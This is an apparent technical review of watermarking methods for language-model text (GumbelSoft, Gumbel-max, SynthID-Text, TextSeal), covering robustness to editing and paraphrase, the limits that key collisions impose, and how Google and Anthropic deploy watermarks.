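Fu and colleagues simulated light editing with a test called T5-span, which replaces randomly selected words with guesses from a second language model. They report that AUROC stayed stable for GumbelSoft and the original watermark but fell significantly for KGW, ITS and DiPmark.

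The researchers attribute this robustness to editing to the strength of the Gumbel-max pattern, which leaves a wide gap between the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked text. A rough calculation supports this for news text. At 40 tokens, the length they used for this test, S would average about 12. Even if editing destroyed three quarters of the signal, S would still be about 3, enough for an AUROC of about 0.98. The robustness therefore depends on having more signal than detection needs, and an answer from the chat model has far less of this surplus.

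Paraphrasing is a much harder test because it changes the wording throughout. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the news continuations, GumbelSoft's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.770, which corresponds to a drop in average S from about 19 to about 1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector missed 78% of the rewritten texts, compared with 0.1% of the originals. GumbelSoft still did better than KGW, ITS and DiPmark, but no better than the original watermark, so the softmax step makes no difference here.

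Fu and colleagues list paraphrasing as a weakness and attribute it to the hash's dependence on the preceding tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because ITS takes its noise from a list by position, and paraphrasing still lowered its score from 0.994 to 0.649. Part of the reason may be that the ITS detector they describe compares text and list position by position, without the alignment step that Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend for text with insertions or deletions.

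### Tests by other researchers

At least one other group has tested GumbelSoft. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, used it as one of eight baselines for their own watermark, LUNA. They tested six languages, including English and Arabic, in two domains each, on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their target was an AUROC above 0.99 with a change of less than 0.1 in median perplexity. LUNA met it in nine of the twelve settings, and no baseline met it in more than two. LUNA also changed perplexity less on average than any baseline. GumbelSoft's larger average change fits the rise in perplexity on news text, although several of the other baselines also distort probabilities.

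Verma and colleagues tested the same sampling step, at the equivalent of τ = 1, on newer and larger models. Their method needs variety because it generates several watermarked responses to a prompt and keeps the one rated highest by a reward model trained on human preferences. With four candidates, the selected responses were at least as truthful as unwatermarked text on all four models in the main test. But this selection could hide a loss of quality in the individual responses.

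Choosing the better of two responses barely weakened detection. Compared with the Gumbel watermark without selection, it raised the miss rate from 2.5% to 3.3% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.2% to 0.3% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, these detectors had false-alarm rates of 4% to 8%, much more lenient than the 1% that Fu and colleagues used.

Meta's researchers have twice compared ways of restoring variety to Gumbel-max watermarks, in *TextSeal* (Sander and colleagues) and *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026). Neither comparison included softmax sampling. None of these four papers repeats the test that the case for GumbelSoft depends on, which compared it with skipping and shifting at equal variety. The evidence for its advantage is still one set of predictable answers from a 2023 chat model.

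## Why variety and detection conflict, and the remedies used since

Skipping and shifting increase variety but weaken the watermark signal, while GumbelSoft increases variety by changing the model's probabilities. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable whenever a watermark uses the same noise vector more than once, which they call a key collision.

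### What a reused noise vector rules out

"Distortion-free" can mean that a watermark preserves the model's probabilities for one token, for one whole text, or for any number of texts taken together. The Gumbel-max watermark preserves them for one token, and for one text if no noise vector repeats within it, but not for several texts together. Suppose a user asks a server twice for a favourite fruit. Without the watermark, the server returns fig both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and fig followed by apple with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. With the watermark, averaged over secret keys, it returns fig twice 20% of the time and never returns fig followed by apple.

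No other watermark can avoid this problem. Let F be the probability of "fig" once the noise vector is fixed. F varies from key to key, and in a distortion-free watermark its average is the model's own probability, p. If two responses share a noise vector, the chance that both contain "fig" is the average of F², whereas under ordinary sampling it is p². The average of F² exceeds p² by exactly the variance of F. The two chances are equal only if F equals p under every key, but then the key has no effect on the text and the watermark can't be detected.

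Wu and colleagues also measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a fixed noise vector moves the probabilities from the model's own. For the Gumbel-max watermark, the average distance is 1 − Σp², or 0.62 in the fruit example. This is also the chance that two ordinary draws would differ, so the watermark removes all the variety that ordinary sampling would produce.

For each of 1,000 prompts, one experiment compared the average quality of 100 watermarked responses with that of 100 unwatermarked ones. In translation, the two averages typically differed by 5.64 BLEU points with the Gumbel-max watermark, compared with 0.77 between two sets of unwatermarked responses.

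Repetition explains nearly all of that gap, so the gap doesn't show that the watermark made translations worse. The average score of 100 identical responses is the score of one response, so it varies much more than the average score of 100 different ones. Under simple sampling theory, this alone would make the gap about 7.1 times the baseline, and the ratio on the test's five quality measures ranges from 6.2 to 7.5.

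The beta-watermark shows the trade-off. It shuffles the vocabulary with the hash, scales the first half of the probability down to a total of β and the second half up to 1 − β, and draws a token at random from the resulting distribution. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 reduces the translation gap from 1.24 points to 0.86, close to the baseline. In a separate text-generation test, the same change reduces the share of watermarked texts detected from 95% to 41% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

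### Why more secret keys don't remove the limit

An operator might try to avoid collisions by using a new secret key for every response. Detection would then require testing a text against every key, because the one that produced it is unknown. If testing one key gives a false alarm with probability p, then testing M keys gives at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. At p = 1%, this probability is 10% for ten keys and 63% for 100, and it approaches 1 as M grows. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys must be finite and that collisions are therefore inevitable.

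This argument assumes a fixed threshold, but an operator can raise it, as with shifting. With a million keys, keeping false alarms at 1% requires raising the threshold for S from 2.33 to about 5.6. A text must be about six times as long to reach the higher threshold, but many long texts could still reach it. Two responses to the same prompt would share a key only one time in a million.

Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Sander and colleagues measured 0.007 milliseconds per token for a plain detector with no second model. At that speed, checking a 400-token text against a million keys would take about 47 minutes. Wu and colleagues leave open the possibility that someone will find a way to supply unlimited keys without collisions.

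### Repetition inside one text

Collisions also occur within a single response when a run of h tokens recurs, which is how the original watermark can get stuck in a loop. Repeated context masking keeps a list of the runs that have already appeared in the response. The server applies the watermark the first time a run appears and draws the next token in the ordinary way after that. This restores the guarantee for a whole text and weakens detection only slightly, because detectors often count repeated runs only once. Sander and colleagues mostly left masking off in their TextSeal experiments, reasoning that repeats are rare when the window covers three or more tokens.

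One of their own results suggests that repeats matter more in long mathematical reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 5,000 solutions under each watermark, with a three-token window. A solution passed if it finished properly, had the right answer and did not repeat any 100-character passage three or more times. Without a watermark, 48.0% of solutions passed, compared with 47.0% under TextSeal, 48.2% under Google's SynthID-Text and 39.8% under the original Gumbel-max watermark. The pass rate doesn't separate loops from wrong answers, but looping could explain the drop for Gumbel-max, the only deterministic watermark of the three.

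Masking resets with each response, so it doesn't stop a repeated prompt from returning the same text. A server could instead keep one list of used phrases across all responses and never reuse a noise vector. The second answer to a prompt would then start without a watermark, which would resume once the wording diverged. On a busy service, though, most common phrases would soon be on the list, and new text would carry less and less of the watermark.

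### Choosing the best of several responses

Generating several responses and keeping the best is a common way to improve a model's output, but it doesn't help when the responses are identical. Verma and colleagues wanted to use this method because they found that watermarks changed how chat models behaved. With the Gumbel-max watermark, Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless questions rose by 43.5%, compared with 14.2% for KGW. Qwen2-7B instead refused less often and gave more unsafe answers. Truthfulness scores fell on all four models in the main test, usually more with KGW.

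Such a large change is surprising for a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities on average. Verma and colleagues suggest that limiting the randomness changes how each response develops. Key collisions could be a more specific cause. Chat software usually places the same marker tokens between a user's question and the model's answer. If the hash covers only those tokens, every answer starts with the same noise vector. A key that favours "I" over "Sure" as the first word could then push many answers toward "I'm sorry". This is a conjecture, but repeating the test with several secret keys would check it. If it is right, the direction of the change should vary with the key.

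Their remedy uses a reward model to pick the best of two to four watermarked responses. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the better of two independent responses scores 0.56σ above the mean on average, and the best of four scores 1.03σ above it. The gain from n responses grows roughly with the square root of log n, so extra responses soon add little. There is no gain if all the responses are identical.

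In tests, choosing the best of two to four watermarked responses largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness to the level of unwatermarked text. Choosing the response with the lowest perplexity did not work, so variety helps only if responses are selected for the right qualities. The comparison favors the remedy because the unwatermarked model had only one attempt at each prompt, and choosing the best of several unwatermarked responses would have raised the baseline. The method also multiplies the computation needed to generate text.

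To get responses that differ, Verma and colleagues draw each token from softmax(log p + g), which is GumbelSoft's sampling step at τ = 1, twice the largest τ that Fu and colleagues tested. For detection, Verma and colleagues describe Aaronson's Exponential score, not the Logits-Addition score that GumbelSoft uses. Their experiments therefore support GumbelSoft's way of generating text at τ = 1 but provide no evidence about its detector.

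### SynthID-Text: a tournament between random candidates

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, preserves each token's average probability and still gives varied responses. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The server draws a pool of candidates at random from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The hash gives every token in the vocabulary a new random bit, 0 or 1, in each round. In each pair, a token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and the server breaks ties at random. The winners are paired again in the next round, and this repeats until one token is left.

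Suppose there is only one round, and the bits are 0 for apple, 1 for pear and 1 for fig. Apple wins only if both candidates are apple, so its chance falls from 50% to 25%. Pear's chance rises from 30% to 45%, and fig's from 20% to 30%. Under another key, apple might have a 1. Averaged over all keys, the gains and losses cancel out, so each fruit keeps its original probability.

With the key fixed, any of the three fruits can still win, so the same prompt can return different answers. The signal is that 75% of the chosen tokens now have a 1, compared with about half in unwatermarked text. A second round with bits 1, 0 and 1 would change the chances to 36% for apple, 20% for pear and 44% for fig. As the number of rounds grows, the probabilities tend to concentrate on a single token, which strengthens the signal and reduces variety. The number of rounds therefore plays much the same role as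 τ in GumbelSoft, but changing it does not alter the average probabilities.

### TextSeal: two keys instead of one

Meta's TextSeal, released in May 2026, keeps the Gumbel-max rule but uses two secret keys. For each token, the server picks the second key with probability α and the first key otherwise, then takes the top-scoring token under that key. Each key preserves the model's token probabilities on average, so a random choice between them does too.

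The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it computes Aaronson's score under both keys and adds the two scores, weighted by 1 − α and α. The key that the server didn't use contributes only noise, so the expected signal strength falls to √(α² + (1 − α)²) times its original value. That is 91% at Meta's default of α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, which gives the most variety, it is 71%, and equally strong evidence requires a text twice as long.

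By this calculation, two keys have no advantage over randomly skipping the watermark. At α = 0.1, two responses to the same prompt use different keys 18% of the time, which gives them a chance to diverge. Skipping about 9.4% of tokens gives the same 18% chance and keeps the same 91% of the signal, and a matching skip rate exists for every α. This comparison is not in Meta's paper. Two keys, however, suit servers that use speculative decoding, in which a fast draft process proposes tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. The server can use one key for accepted tokens and the other for replacements.

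Sander and colleagues compared two-key selection with three other remedies, but not with GumbelSoft. They used Qwen 3.5-27B, a much newer and larger model than the ones Fu and colleagues tested, and 1,000 prompts from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for plain explanations. They generated two responses of up to 2,048 tokens each for every prompt, and measured Self-BLEU and detection strength across a range of settings.

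- Stochastic mixing combines the keyed random number with a coin toss. It did worst, because it reached similar detection only with much more repetition.
- Periodic skipping turns the watermark off for some tokens. It fell short of the best two methods.
- "Entropy-normalized" skipping turns the watermark off when the winning token's random number is low for a token of that probability. It did slightly better than two keys where detection was strongest.
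- Two-key selection stayed close to entropy-normalized skipping across the whole range.

Entropy-normalized skipping gives every token the same chance of being skipped, however predictable it is, because the threshold adjusts to the winning token's probability. This keeps the method distortion-free. With a fixed threshold, the server would skip likely tokens more often. In one of Meta's examples, that changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.858 and 0.142.

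The result for periodic skipping is harder to interpret because the paper describes the method in two ways. The main text describes skipping at fixed intervals, while the appendix describes an independent random choice for each token. With fixed intervals, two responses skip the same positions, so getting an 18% chance to diverge means skipping 18% of tokens. That leaves 82% of the signal, compared with 91% for independent choices. If the experiment used fixed intervals, it put ordinary skipping at a disadvantage.

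Meta's researchers were testing their own method, though they do report that a rival beat it slightly at one end of the range.

They also report that TextSeal gives stronger detection than SynthID-Text at equal variety. Part of that lead may come from TextSeal's detector, which gives more weight to tokens where the next word is hard for a second language model to predict, since those tokens carry most of the signal. In one test, the median p-value (the chance that unwatermarked text would score as high) was about 1 in 60,000 without these weights. It fell to 1 in 1.6 million with a small second model, and to 1 in 160 million with the 27-billion-parameter model itself. For SynthID-Text, the researchers used a test without such weights, after failing to reproduce comparable results with the trained detector that its designers propose.

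In a human study of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, raters preferred the TextSeal version in 643 cases, the unwatermarked version in 620, and neither in the rest. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm a single answer, but the raters never compared two watermarked answers to the same question. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that reduced variety could still affect brainstorming and choosing the best of several responses.

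### What companies use

Google runs SynthID-Text in its Gemini models. Anthropic has adopted a version of the same method for Claude, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies offering AI systems in the EU to mark AI-generated content, with a transition period for older models. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

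Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings. The detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers, so most users can't test the watermark themselves.

Neither of these pages explains what happens when a user sends the same prompt twice. Anthropic says the key and a few preceding words determine the next word. Taken literally, that would mean the same prompt always produces the same answer, as with the original Gumbel-max watermark. The published SynthID-Text method avoids this by drawing its candidates at random, but the overlap between two answers depends on the number of tournament rounds, which neither page gives for Claude.

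The quality evidence Anthropic cites doesn't establish whether watermarked responses stay varied either. Google served watermarked responses to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who rate one response at a time would not notice if a second request returned nearly the same text.

Google's SynthID-Text and Anthropic's version of it are different watermarks from GumbelSoft. Anthropic tells its users that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness behind each word choice. GumbelSoft would not fit that description, because it also makes unlikely words more common.
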